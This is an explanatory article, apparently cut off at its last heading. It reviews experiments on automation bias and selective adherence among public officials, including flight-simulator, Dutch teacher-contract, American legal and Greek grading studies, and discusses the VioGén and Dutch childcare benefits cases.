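# Experiments on automation bias and selective adherence among public officials

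## What are automation bias and selective adherence, and how are they measured?

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output despite contrary evidence, or without looking for any. Selective adherence is the tendency to follow advice more often when it fits a stereotype or a view one already holds. Both tendencies matter in government because police officers, judges and caseworkers now receive computed scores about individual people, and their employers expect them to notice when a score is wrong.

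In January 2022 Lobna Hemid told police near Madrid that her husband regularly punched and kicked her. That day he had beaten her with a piece of a wooden shoe rack. An officer entered answers to 35 yes-or-no questions into VioGén, the Spanish Interior Ministry's system for estimating the risk that an abuser will attack again. VioGén returned "low risk", the second lowest of its five levels. According to The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), the police accepted the score and gave Hemid no further protection that night, and her husband killed her seven weeks later.

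Spanish police can manually raise the risk level that VioGén assigns, as The Markup's *Police Are Looking to Algorithms to Predict Domestic Violence* (2022) noted, but they keep it unchanged about 95% of the time.

Neither the killing nor the 95% acceptance rate demonstrates automation bias. Nobody knows which risk level the officer would have chosen without VioGén, and a police report noted that Hemid was tired and wanted to go home, so her answers may have lacked detail. Officers could accept 95% of scores because they deferred blindly, or because the scores mostly matched what they already thought. The figure is also old. BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* traces it to a 2014 study, and a revised system, VioGén 2, went into service in October 2024, according to Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy and Democratic Memory (2025). Telling these explanations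 apart requires knowing what similar officials do with the same file when the score is different or absent.

### Why an official stays in the process

VioGén is a decision aid, a system that gives an official a score, prediction or recommendation but leaves the decision to them. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, gives other examples. Judges consult risk assessments before they release or sentence defendants, and child-services workers use predictive models to choose which families to investigate. AI in a broader sense is now common in government. According to the OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026), 27 of 36 member countries used it in public services in 2025, up from 22 of 33 two years earlier. That count includes chatbots, so it is a poor measure of how many officials work with risk scores.

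Software appeals to public agencies partly because they are short of staff. *AI and Government Workers* (Shorey, 2025) describes American state and local offices that cannot fill their vacancies and turn to software to make up the shortfall. Staff shortages also affect the people meant to check the software. A police union told The New York Times that in parts of Spain one officer is responsible for more than 100 victims.

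Green explains the case for keeping that person using the example of the street-level bureaucrat, an official who applies policy to individual people with some discretion. Such officials have to treat like cases alike, which favours fixed rules, but they also have to respond to individual circumstances, which fixed rules handle badly. An algorithm is consistent and often more accurate on average, but it makes errors and cannot adapt to circumstances its designers did not foresee. Legislators who keep an official in the process hope to get the strengths of both. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) divide the corrective part of the official's role into correcting errors, correcting for the situation and correcting bias.

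Many laws now require human oversight, meaning that a person can review a system's output and reject it if necessary. This helps only if officials override (depart from) the system's advice mostly when it is wrong. Automation bias would make them override it too rarely. With selective adherence, an official might override often, and so look diligent in the statistics, but correct the errors that hurt one group and leave those that hurt another.

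### Omission and commission in a flight simulator

The idea of automation bias comes from research on cockpits. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, quotes the definition by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This can lead to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system missed it, and commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong prompt, either without checking it or despite contradictory information.

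*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared error rates in a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. The unaided group was needed because anyone who watches a screen for an hour will miss things. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details, and its figures match the published ones. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight trials of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched a set of gauges and a map, and they had to press the right button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a waypoint. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this half that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always accurate, so participants could find the right answer on the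 screen whenever the aid and the instruments disagreed.

The aid worked properly on 88 of 100 events. It gave no prompt on six events and a false prompt, contradicted by the instruments, on the other six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that had no prompt (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). Aided students followed an average of 3.92 of the six false prompts (about 65%), and nearly a quarter of these students followed all six. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) reported the same rates from the published article.

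The omission result is more informative than the commission result because it has a control group of students without an aid. Those students had no false prompts to follow, so they could not serve as a control for commission errors.

Accounts of this experiment tend to leave out that the aid also helped, which would matter to an agency deciding whether to adopt one. Aided students responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events and unaided students to 83.68. Aided students gave about eleven more correct responses on the events the aid handled properly and about six fewer on the twelve where it failed.

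A belief that the aid was infallible does not explain why the students deferred to it. On average they estimated its reliability at about 82%, below the actual 94%. Students who made more errors tended to agree that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and waypoints. According to Aviation Today, Skitka's explanations include the wish to save mental effort and the habit of making less effort when sharing a task, in this case with a computer.

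It is unclear how far this carries over to public officials such as caseworkers and police officers. The students had little at stake beyond course credit. Professional pilots did something similar in a related simulation, where almost all of them shut down an engine after a false fire warning, although they said afterwards that the warning alone would not have justified it. But later studies of AI advice are divided. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that did not had experts doing a task from their own field, while five of the nine that did recruited paid online workers for judgements in which they had no stake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that the size and persistence of the effect seem to vary with the task, the interface and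 how accountable people are.

### Selective adherence and motivated reasoning

Public administration researchers had a different reason to worry. Earlier studies in their field had found evidence of motivated reasoning, in which people seek out and interpret information in ways that protect their existing beliefs. Public decision-makers gave more weight to information that suited their beliefs and contested information that did not, even when it was as plain as a performance indicator. This is confirmation bias if the information's reliability does not justify the extra weight. Related research on discrimination had found that officials respond to cues that match a group stereotype, sometimes without being aware of it.

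In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) expected officials to follow a bad score more readily if it was for someone from a negatively stereotyped group, because the score would match the stereotype. They called this pattern selective adherence and tested for it with decisions about teachers' contracts. They also expected algorithms to make it worse, because officials could feel free to act on a prejudice when a seemingly neutral number supported it.

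The term "selective adherence" now also covers favouring congruent advice, which is advice that agrees with what the official would have decided without it, whatever group the person in the case belongs to. Evidence that officials favour advice matching stereotypes does not show that they favour congruent advice, or vice versa.

It is also harder to say when a preference for congruent advice is a mistake. Suppose a caseworker is 90% sure, on good grounds, that a claim is honest, and a system that is right 80% of the time flags it as fraud. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, the odds of honesty fall from 9 to 1 to 9 to 4, or about 69%, so the caseworker should reject the flag. A colleague who began at 70% should accept it, because the same flag leaves only a 37% chance that the claim is honest. Both would follow advice that the claim was honest,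 so the first caseworker follows only congruent advice without being biased. To show confirmation bias, an experimenter has to know how reliable the advice was and how good the official's own evidence was. A difference in how officials respond is harder to defend in this way if the experiment changes only a person's name, since everything else in the file stays the same.

Officials can also err by trusting a system too little. Algorithm aversion means rejecting algorithmic advice that one would accept from an equally accurate human. People seem especially prone to it after seeing an algorithm make a mistake.

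### Four measures

Researchers use four quantities as evidence about these tendencies, and some findings that appear to conflict are simply answers to different questions.

| Measure | What researchers compare | What a large value suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Source effect | How often people follow the same advice under an algorithm's name and under a human's name | Deference to algorithms in particular (or, if negative, algorithm aversion) |
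| Rate of accepting wrong advice | How often people follow advice that is wrong, ideally against their error rate without it | Poor correction of errors, whoever gave the advice |
| Effect of congruent advice | How often people follow advice that agrees with their own prior view and advice that does not | Selective adherence to a prior view |
| Effect of the decision subject's group | How often people follow the same advice about members of different groups | Selective adherence to a stereotype |

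Alon-Barkat and Busuioc argue for measuring the source effect because earlier experiments on risk scores compared people who saw a score with people who saw no advice. That design cannot separate the influence of an algorithm from the influence of any expert who offers a number. They add that a test of automation bias needs something in the file that contradicts the advice, since following it may otherwise be sensible.

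Researchers measure the rate of accepting wrong advice in a looser and a stricter way. The flight simulator experiment used the looser one, counting the false prompts that students followed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work with AI, describes the stricter one, which a review by Goddard and colleagues proposed in 2012. Researchers record people's judgement first, then show them wrong advice and count how many abandon a correct answer. This leaves out the people who would have been wrong anyway.

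Wrong advice can make even experts much less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. All the suggestions were presented as an AI's, so the experiment cannot show whether the same doctors would have resisted the same mistakes from a senior colleague.

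### One invented experiment, read three ways

Suppose 400 benefit caseworkers each read one claim. The documents show that the claim is valid, but a fraud score wrongly recommends rejecting it. The researchers vary two details at random: whether the score comes from an algorithm or from a human investigator, and whether the claimant's name suggests the ethnic majority or a minority. Each combination goes to 100 caseworkers, and this is how many of them follow the score and reject the claim:

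| | Majority name | Minority name |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's score | 50 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Investigator's score | 50 of 100 | 70 of 100 |

A further 100 caseworkers see the claim without any score, and 10 of them reject it.

In each row, 120 of 200 caseworkers follow the score, so the source effect is zero. A researcher who equates automation bias with the source effect will report no automation bias. Yet 60% of these caseworkers rejected a valid claim when they saw a wrong score, compared with 10% without one. They are failing badly as a check on the algorithm, even though they would have failed just as badly with a human adviser. In the columns, 140 of 200 follow the score for a minority name and 100 of 200 for a majority name, a gap of 20 percentage points. The effect of congruent advice remains unknown because nobody asked the caseworkers for their own view before they saw the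 score.

This is a survey experiment, in which the researchers randomly vary details of a described case, or vignette, and compare respondents' decisions. Because assignment is random, the groups differ only in those details, apart from chance. The experiment is less realistic than actual casework, since no claimant loses any money and respondents may guess what the researchers are testing. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc point out that vignette studies have often failed to detect discrimination, and that one likely reason is that respondents give the socially acceptable answer. Finding no ethnic gap in such a study is therefore rather weak evidence that officials treat ethnic groups alike at work.

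The example has a 2 × 2 factorial design because it varies two details and uses every combination of their two versions. Every respondent counts towards both comparisons. The researchers can also look for an interaction, which here would mean that the ethnic gap is wider for the algorithm's score than for the investigator's. The gap is 20 points in both rows, so there is no interaction. Real interactions are hard to detect because each cell holds only a quarter of the sample.

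Papers in this field usually report such gaps as odds ratios. The odds of following the advice are the number of people who follow it divided by the number who do not. Here the odds are 140 to 60, or 2.33, for minority names and 100 to 100, or 1, for majority names, so the odds ratio is 2.33 divided by 1, or 2.33. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference. Caseworkers are only 1.4 times as likely to follow the score for a minority claimant, however, because they follow it 70% of the time for minority names and 50% of the time for majority names. The odds ratio is close to this ratio of percentages when few people follow the advice and further from it when many do.

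A 95% confidence interval shows how uncertain an estimate is because the sample is limited. If researchers repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals they computed would contain the true value. The interval for the ethnic gap runs from 1.55 to 3.52, which excludes 1, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The odds ratio for the source effect is exactly 1, but its interval runs from 0.67 to 1.49, so a true difference of nearly ten percentage points in either direction would also fit the data. With 4,000 caseworkers and the same percentages, that interval would narrow to between 0.88 and 1.13.

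## Do officials follow an algorithm more than a human expert?

In three experiments by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc in the Netherlands, people were not significantly more likely to follow a score from an algorithm than one from a team of human consultants. Citizens followed the two about equally often, and civil servants followed the algorithm less often. In newer experiments in the United States and Greece, professionals gave an algorithm slightly more weight than a human, but only for some tasks and in comparison with some humans.

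### Three teachers and two permanent jobs

Each Dutch participant played a board member of a fictional high school that had hired three teachers for a trial year and could keep only two. The participant had to choose which one to let go. A table showed a personnel officer's short written evaluation of each teacher, one positive, one mixed and one negative. It also showed a score from 1 to 10 predicting how well each teacher would perform. The scores were 4, 6 and 8, and the researchers told all participants that the scoring method was 95% accurate.

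About half of the participants, chosen at random, read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores. The rest read that consultants had.

The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation. Her evaluation was the best of the three in one version of the table and the mixed one in another. Participants therefore had to side with either the score or the personnel officer, and the researchers counted them as following the score if they let the lowest-scoring teacher go. The researchers had in mind Sarah Wysocki, an American teacher who lost her job because of an algorithm's score despite a good reputation. They modelled the 1-to-10 scale on COMPAS, a risk score that American courts consult before trial.

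The first study, in February 2020, sampled 605 citizens from a commercial online panel, and the second sampled another 904 in March. Citizens are a less strange choice than they may seem, because Dutch school boards include volunteers such as parents. The third study, in February 2021, sampled 1,345 civil servants from ministries, municipalities, provinces, water boards, the defence sector and the police. (The second and third studies also varied the low-scoring teacher's ethnicity.)

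The civil servants in the sample were not representative of the Dutch civil service. Women made up 28.5% of the sample, compared with 42.0% of the service. The sample was also older (55.4 years on average, compared with 46.3) and more likely to have higher education (71%, compared with 50%). The participants had signed up for a survey panel themselves, and 41% of those invited took part. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc did not find that the effect of the algorithm label varied significantly with gender, age or education, so a more representative sample might have answered similarly. The decision, about hiring teachers, was outside the civil servants' own jobs, and they did not necessarily know anything about the subject.

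| Sample | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% | 0.96 (0.58 to 1.58) |
| 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% | 1.16 (0.75 to 1.80) |
| Both citizen samples together | 11.1% | 10.5% | 1.07 (0.77 to 1.48) |
| 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% | 0.54 (0.34 to 0.83) |

Roughly nine in ten participants in the Dutch experiment overrode the score, whoever they thought had produced it, and most of them dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation instead. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, cites another experiment that found similar reluctance. Participants who saw an algorithm's advice changed their prediction about a defendant in only 7% of cases.

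Among the civil servants, about 32 of 662 (4.8%) followed the algorithm and 59 of 683 (8.6%) followed the consultants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had predicted that more would follow the algorithm. They attribute the result mainly to timing, since the survey went out weeks after the Dutch government fell over the childcare benefits scandal, which involved a discriminatory algorithm at the tax authority. They support this explanation with results from the 498 civil servants who said they had not known that public bodies use algorithms. In this group, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% followed the consultants, a difference that is not statistically significant.

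This is weak support for the scandal explanation. If the 498 were split about evenly between the two labels, the odds ratio is about 0.77, with an interval from roughly 0.4 to 1.5. That range includes both 1 and 0.54, the figure for the civil servants as a whole. The explanation may well be right, but this group is too small to confirm it.

### How large an effect could the citizen studies have missed?

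The most precise estimate comes from the two citizen samples combined. Of the citizens who saw the consultants' score, 10.5% followed it. The interval for the odds ratio comparing the algorithm with the consultants runs from 0.77 to 1.48, so the true rate for the algorithm could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to about 15%.

The studies therefore rule out a large source effect among Dutch citizens doing this task. They would almost certainly have detected it if the word "algorithm" had doubled the rate to 21%, but a rise of four percentage points is still possible. A rise of that size would lead an agency making 10,000 such decisions a year to dismiss about 400 more people based on a score that other evidence contradicted.

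The first study also had less statistical power than planned. The researchers calculated that 605 people would give them an 80% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 1.5 if 30% of participants followed the consultants. Only 11.9% did, which reduced that chance to just over 50%. This is one reason to prefer the pooled figures.

For the civil servants, the same calculation starts from 8.6% and gives a rate for the algorithm of between about 3% and 7%. The data do rule out a preference for the algorithm in this group, on this task and in that month.

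### Why a source effect of zero says little about wrong advice

The teacher-contract experiments cannot show whether people reject wrong scores, because the teachers were invented and there was no fact about who would have taught well. A participant who believed the score was 95% accurate had reasonable grounds to trust it over one personnel officer's paragraph. The nine in ten who overrode it may have been exercising good judgement or ignoring the better evidence.

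The experiments also lacked a group that saw the table without scores, so it is unclear how many participants would have let the same teacher go anyway, though some probably would have. Among the citizens, 9.0% of those in the algorithm groups and 7.2% of those in the consultant groups chose the third teacher, who had neither the lowest score nor the worst evaluation. This suggests that some of the 11% who "followed" the score may also have chosen carelessly or for reasons of their own.

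The layout also put the contrary evidence beside the score in the same small table, so nobody had to look for it. An official at work may have to open another file, call a colleague or visit a family to find it. The researchers dropped citizens who failed an attention check or finished the survey in under three minutes. This is standard practice and keeps out people who click at random, but theories of automation bias describe exactly the kind of official who rushes through a file.

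Each participant made only one decision, so nobody had time to learn that the system was usually right or to get bored with checking it. Other experiments use repeated decisions. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people at the US Military Academy and members of the public each classified ten aircraft.

The human adviser was also unusual. Consultants who give every teacher a whole number from 1 to 10, with a stated accuracy of 95%, are about as similar to an algorithm as people can be. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after an AI's recommendation, criticises such designs because a human adviser selected to resemble an AI is not typical and may give participants odd beliefs about where the advice comes from.

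Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had good reason to use identical numbers, which isolate the effect of the label. But when a real agency replaces an expert's opinion with a score, the format and content of the advice change along with its source. Officials might defer to a precise-looking number more than to a consultant's letter, and this experiment would not detect that difference.

### Why did pilots defer when Dutch citizens did not?

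To explain how their results fit with repeated findings of automation bias in aviation and health care, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that people in those fields use reliable automation every day and have learned to trust it. Most of the Dutch citizens had little idea that governments used algorithms, and many of the civil servants knew of them through a scandal. If this explanation is right, deference could grow as officials gain experience with systems that work well.

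The explanation is plausible, but two findings fit it poorly. About 21% of the citizens who saw the algorithm's score said they already knew that public bodies used algorithms, and this knowledge had no significant effect on whether they followed the score, although knowing that such systems exist is not the same as using a good one. The students in Skitka and colleagues' flight simulator also deferred to a new aid, which they had not had years to learn to trust.

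The results of the flight simulator and Dutch experiments may differ less than they seem to. The flight simulator experiment had no human adviser, so we don't know whether its students followed the computer more than they would have followed a person. That difference could have been near zero too. The students also had several tasks at once, whereas the Dutch participants had only a single table to read.

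### American police officers and lawyers

The broadest evidence on people whose profession brings them closer to such tools comes from *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms* (Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 1,019 Americans in late 2022. Of these, 29% had worked in law enforcement, 31% as paralegals and 42% as lawyers or law students, and some had held more than one of these jobs. Only 3% had been judges, too few to analyse separately, and the sample was not limited to people who handle criminal cases.

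In the first of three experiments, respondents read short profiles of real defendants from Florida and estimated how likely each was to commit another felony within two years. They could then revise their answer after seeing a second estimate, attributed at random to an algorithm, a judge with more than ten years' experience or a survey of 286 people like themselves.

The researchers measured how far each respondent moved towards the advice:

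weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

A respondent who starts at 40%, sees advice of 60% and moves to 45% has moved 5 of the 20 points toward the advice, so the weight is 0.25. A weight of 0 means the respondent ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely. This measure can detect a slight shift that a yes-or-no choice would hide.

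Respondents gave the algorithm about 6% more weight than the judge, and the judge about 12% more weight than the survey. The first difference is statistically significant, but it depends on the measure used. When the researchers instead measured how far the final estimates were from the advice, respondents ended up only about one point closer to the algorithm than to the judge, which could be chance. An earlier experiment by Kennedy and others found the same 6% difference in a national sample, so the professionals behaved much like the public.

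Most respondents trusted their own judgment over the advice. In 79% of cases they gave the advice less than half of the possible weight, whatever its source. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) describes earlier experiments in which lay people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, while 70 national security professionals relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did. But those professionals, too, heavily discounted any advice they received, which looks more like confidence in their own forecasts than algorithm aversion.

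The labels in the American experiment also differed in more than the word "algorithm". Respondents read that the algorithm drew on a statistical analysis of thousands of past defendants, but were told only the judge's years of experience. A respondent who cared only about evidence might reasonably have preferred the algorithm's larger sample.

In the second experiment, respondents imagined that they were a judge and said how likely they would be to approve a warrant to search a robbery suspect's home. They read that an anonymous informant, an eyewitness or a facial recognition program had identified the suspect with 75% certainty. Support for the warrant was about 5% higher with the eyewitness or the program than with the informant. According to the article's introduction, respondents relied on the program more than on eyewitnesses, but its results show nearly identical support for the two.

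The third experiment concerned a defendant who had pleaded guilty to conspiring to transport cocaine. State guidelines suggested 5 to 15 years in prison, and an adviser recommended only two. Respondents followed the recommendation about as closely when it came from an algorithm as when it came from an experienced judge, and more closely when it came from a probation officer or a prosecutor. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that leniency is more persuasive from someone who might be expected to argue for a harsher sentence. They also note that American courts do not yet routinely use AI to recommend sentences, so respondents may have had less confidence in the technology.

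The same professionals put an algorithm above an anonymous informant, level with an eyewitness, level with or slightly above a judge, and below a probation officer. The source effect therefore depends on which human the algorithm is compared with. For an agency that wants to know what a new system will change, the relevant comparison is with whoever advises its officials now.

People's stated opinions of algorithms poorly predicted how they used the advice. One respondent wrote that algorithms "aren't super reliable for human behaviors" and then changed their predictions to match the algorithm's exactly. Another called algorithms good but gave the advice no weight. Surveys that ask officials whether they trust AI may therefore not predict well how they will use it.

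The three experiments measured respondents' willingness to take advice, which is desirable when the advice is good. None of them showed respondents advice that the researchers knew to be wrong.

### Greek teachers and a wrong grade

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, filled this gap with a task that had a right answer. They asked 1,339 practising teachers in Greece to review a student's exercise that already had a grade of 5 out of 10. A checklist told the teachers which of the five answers were correct. The student deserved an 8 in the harsh version, where four answers were correct, and a 2 in the lenient version, where only one was. The grade was always wrong by three marks, and the teachers could work this out from the checklist. The researchers randomly attributed the grade to an AI system or a human colleague, and each teacher then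 entered the grade they thought fair.

When the grade was too harsh, teachers who thought a colleague had given it ended up an average of 1.4 marks away from the correct grade, while those who thought an AI had given it ended up 1.6 marks away. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, including their subject and county, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label added 0.30 marks to the error, with an interval from 0.10 to 0.50. Their headline figure, that the AI label made the remaining error 22% larger, comes from this adjusted estimate. The unadjusted difference of 0.2 marks is an increase of about 14%.

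When the grade was too lenient, the label made no significant difference, but the estimate is imprecise. Its interval of −0.63 to 0.41 does not exclude an effect as large as the one for harsh grades. However, the researchers report a significant difference between the harsh and lenient cases when they analyse both together. If this difference holds up, it matters for public agencies because a harsh error can deprive someone of a grade, a benefit or their liberty.

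The researchers suggest that the label mattered for harsh grades in particular because strictness made the AI seem competent. They asked teachers to rate the grader's ability after the grading task, and they attribute most of the effect to these ratings. But their descriptive results show that teachers rated the human grader's ability higher than the AI's in both versions, and only the size of the gap changed. People may also use ratings they give after a decision to justify it. The evidence for the label's effect is much stronger than the evidence for this explanation, because the label was randomly assigned.

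The teachers left a large error in place under either label. When the harsh grade was attributed to a colleague, they corrected on average only a little over half of the three-mark error, leaving 1.4 marks, even though the answers were already marked for them. The AI label added only 0.2 or 0.3 marks to that. No group graded the exercise from scratch, so the experiment can't separate deference to the suggested 5 from ordinary disagreement about the fair grade.

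The Greek and Dutch experiments both put the contrary evidence in plain view, asked for one decision and changed only the label on the advice. Several differences could account for their different results. The Greek teachers were doing a task from their own profession, and their human adviser was a colleague, who may carry less authority than the Dutch studies' consultants, with their stated accuracy of 95%. The Greek teachers could also move a grade by half a mark, while Dutch participants could only decide whether to let the lowest-scoring teacher go. A Dutch participant who gave the algorithm a little extra weight but still sided with the personnel officer would therefore have counted as ignoring it.

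## Do officials follow advice more when it fits an ethnic stereotype?

Dutch citizens in Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's second experiment were somewhat more likely to let the lowest-scoring teacher go if she had a Moroccan surname. Civil servants who did the same task eleven months later were less likely to let her go if she had one. The citizens' result is better known but statistically weaker. Neither experiment can separate bias in how people use a score from a general bias for or against a Moroccan-Dutch teacher.

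### A Moroccan surname beside the lowest score

In the first teacher-contract experiment, all three teachers had typical Dutch surnames (Verhagen, Jansen and den Heijer). In the second, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc kept those names for about half of the participants. For the rest, they gave the teacher with the lowest score the surname El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people with a Moroccan background. They chose this group because other Dutch people often stereotype it negatively. They analysed only the 792 participants of Dutch descent because they assumed that people with a migration background hold such stereotypes less strongly.

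Of the 409 participants who saw only Dutch surnames, 8.6% (about 35 people) let the lowest-scoring teacher go. Of the 383 who saw that teacher named El Amrani, 12.3% (about 47 people) did. At the first group's rate, about 33 people would have let El Amrani go, so the finding depends on the decisions of about 14 people.

The odds ratio is 1.50, with an interval from 0.95 to 2.40. The article says the Moroccan-Dutch teacher was 50% more likely to lose her contract, but 50% is the increase in her odds. Her probability of losing it was 43% higher.

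Whether the result counts as statistically significant depends on the test. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the surname had no effect. If differences in both directions count, the p-value is .083, which is above the usual threshold of .05. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had registered their prediction in advance, so they also calculated a one-sided p-value, which counts only differences in the predicted direction and is .042. The one-sided test is legitimate, but if one fewer participant had let El Amrani go, its p-value would also have been slightly above .05.

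Two further checks support the result. The gap was similar whether the lowest-scoring teacher had the best written evaluation or the mixed one, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for participants' age, gender, education and income. When they kept only people who had read the task properly, the gap changed a little and was no longer significant in this smaller group.

### How much of the gap came from the algorithm?

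Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had expected the gap to be wider for the algorithm's score than for the consultants'. The table shows how often participants let the lowest-scoring teacher go.

| Sample and source of the score | Dutch surname | Moroccan surname | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens, algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% | +1.0 |
| Citizens, consultants | 6.2% | 12.9% | +6.7 |
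| Citizens, both sources | 8.6% | 12.3% | +3.7 |
| Civil servants, algorithm | 5.9% | 2.7% | −3.2 |
| Civil servants, consultants | 10.7% | 7.1% | −3.6 |
| Civil servants, both sources | 8.3% | 5.0% | −3.3 |

Citizens who saw the algorithm's score let the two teachers go at nearly the same rate, with 23 of 216 (10.6%) letting the Dutch-named teacher go and 22 of 189 (11.6%) letting El Amrani go. Almost the whole gap comes from citizens who saw the consultants' score, where 12 of 193 (6.2%) let the Dutch-named teacher go and 25 of 194 (12.9%) let El Amrani go.

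This is the opposite of what the researchers predicted, but it does not show that algorithms protect minorities, because the two gaps may differ only by chance (p = .147 for the interaction between surname and source).

The article concludes that selective adherence occurs with both human and algorithmic advice. This conclusion is stronger than the data support. The non-significant interaction means only that the experiment failed to detect a difference between the two gaps, not that they are equal. In the algorithm group alone, the odds ratio is about 1.1, with an interval from roughly 0.6 to 2.1. That range includes no effect, a doubling of the odds and a sizeable effect in the opposite direction.

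The experiment therefore offers modest evidence that citizens act more readily on a low score for a Moroccan-Dutch teacher, but almost no evidence that they do so when an algorithm produced the score. Descriptions of the research often omit this distinction. *What influence does AI have on public sector decision-makers?*, a summary on the website of Busuioc's university, VU Amsterdam, reports "selective adherence to algorithms" but does not mention that the result for civil servants was in the opposite direction.

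### The civil servants' result

The third experiment repeated the surname comparison with 1,203 civil servants of Dutch descent. Of those who saw a Dutch surname, 8.3% (50 of 603) let the lowest-scoring teacher go, compared with 5.0% (30 of 600) of those who saw the surname El Amrani. The odds ratio is 0.57, with an interval from 0.35 to 0.91. The gap was about the same for both sources of advice.

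In a two-sided test, the civil servants' result is significant (p = .020) and the citizens' result is not. The citizens' result is significant only in a one-sided test. The civil servants' result could not have been significant in that test, because it went in the direction that nobody had predicted.

If the surname had the same effect on citizens and civil servants, results this far apart would turn up less than 1% of the time. Small changes in the procedure probably don't explain the difference. The civil servants' survey had no attention check and always gave the lowest-scoring teacher the best written evaluation, but the gap among citizens had been similar with either evaluation.

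Overall, the two samples let a Dutch-named teacher go at almost the same rate (8.6% and 8.3%), but 12.3% of the citizens let El Amrani go, compared with 5.0% of the civil servants.

### What happened in the childcare benefits scandal?

The Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal a few weeks before the civil servants' survey. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal explains both the surname result and the civil servants' reluctance to follow the algorithm. They also call the scandal a textbook example of what happens when biased officials use a biased algorithm.

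In July 2020 the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, an account of how the benefits office used applicants' nationality. The benefit covers part of the cost of formal childcare, and about 583,000 households received it. The office, a branch of the tax authority, paid parents in advance and checked afterwards, so a mistake in an application could leave a family owing thousands of euros.

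From 2013 the office used a model to find doubtful applications before it paid them. The model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications and gave each new or amended application a risk score from 0 to 1. It used several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare provider. Another indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Not having it raised the score but could not produce a high score by itself. The surviving records show this indicator in use from March 2016 to October 2018, and the tax authority said it had been in use since 2013.

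Alon-Barkat and Busuioc write that most of the wrongly accused families had dual nationality, but the model did not use dual nationality as an indicator. It treated anyone with Dutch nationality as Dutch, whatever other nationality they held, so a Dutch citizen called El Amrani would not have received a higher score because of her nationality.

The applications with the highest scores went to an official for manual review. The office withheld payment until the official had dealt with the file, according to a 2023 government letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament. Officials could check the applicant's details, phone them, ask for documents or call them in to the counter. But Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, found that officials could not see which indicators had raised the score. They therefore had no way of judging whether the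 model had flagged the file for a good reason.

Officials could see the applicant's nationality. In its answers in Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Azarkan (DENK) aan de Staatssecretarissen van Financiën* (2022), the government adds that they could also see a Dutch applicant's second nationality, but denies that they selected people on that basis. It also states that until the end of October 2019 the office applied the rules strictly in these manual reviews, focusing on preventing abuse.

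The data protection authority concluded that the nationality indicator was discriminatory. The indicator made a manual check more likely for foreign nationals who were entitled to the benefit, such as citizens of other EU countries who had registered with a Dutch municipality. The office could have used a fairer indicator that combined nationality with registration and residence status. The authority did not find enough evidence to establish racial discrimination. It also decided that the EU's restrictions on fully automated decisions did not apply to the flagged applications, because an official reviewed them. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021) imposed fines totalling €2.75 million on the finance minister.

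Officials also singled out nationalities without prompting from the model. In 2014 they received a tip about false deductions on the tax returns of 120 to 150 people, which investigators had linked to a Ghanaian institution in Amsterdam. They then requested data on everyone with Ghanaian nationality who had recently applied for a benefit, including 6,047 applicants for childcare benefit. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens could not establish why such a limited tip had led to such a wide search. The officials' own analysis showed no clear link between nationality and abuse. In another case, two identity numbers from an earlier fraud investigation led them to request data on all 363 Bulgarians who had applied for childcare benefit over seven months. The authority judged the use of nationality in these fraud investigations discriminatory too.

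### Was the scandal a case of selective adherence?

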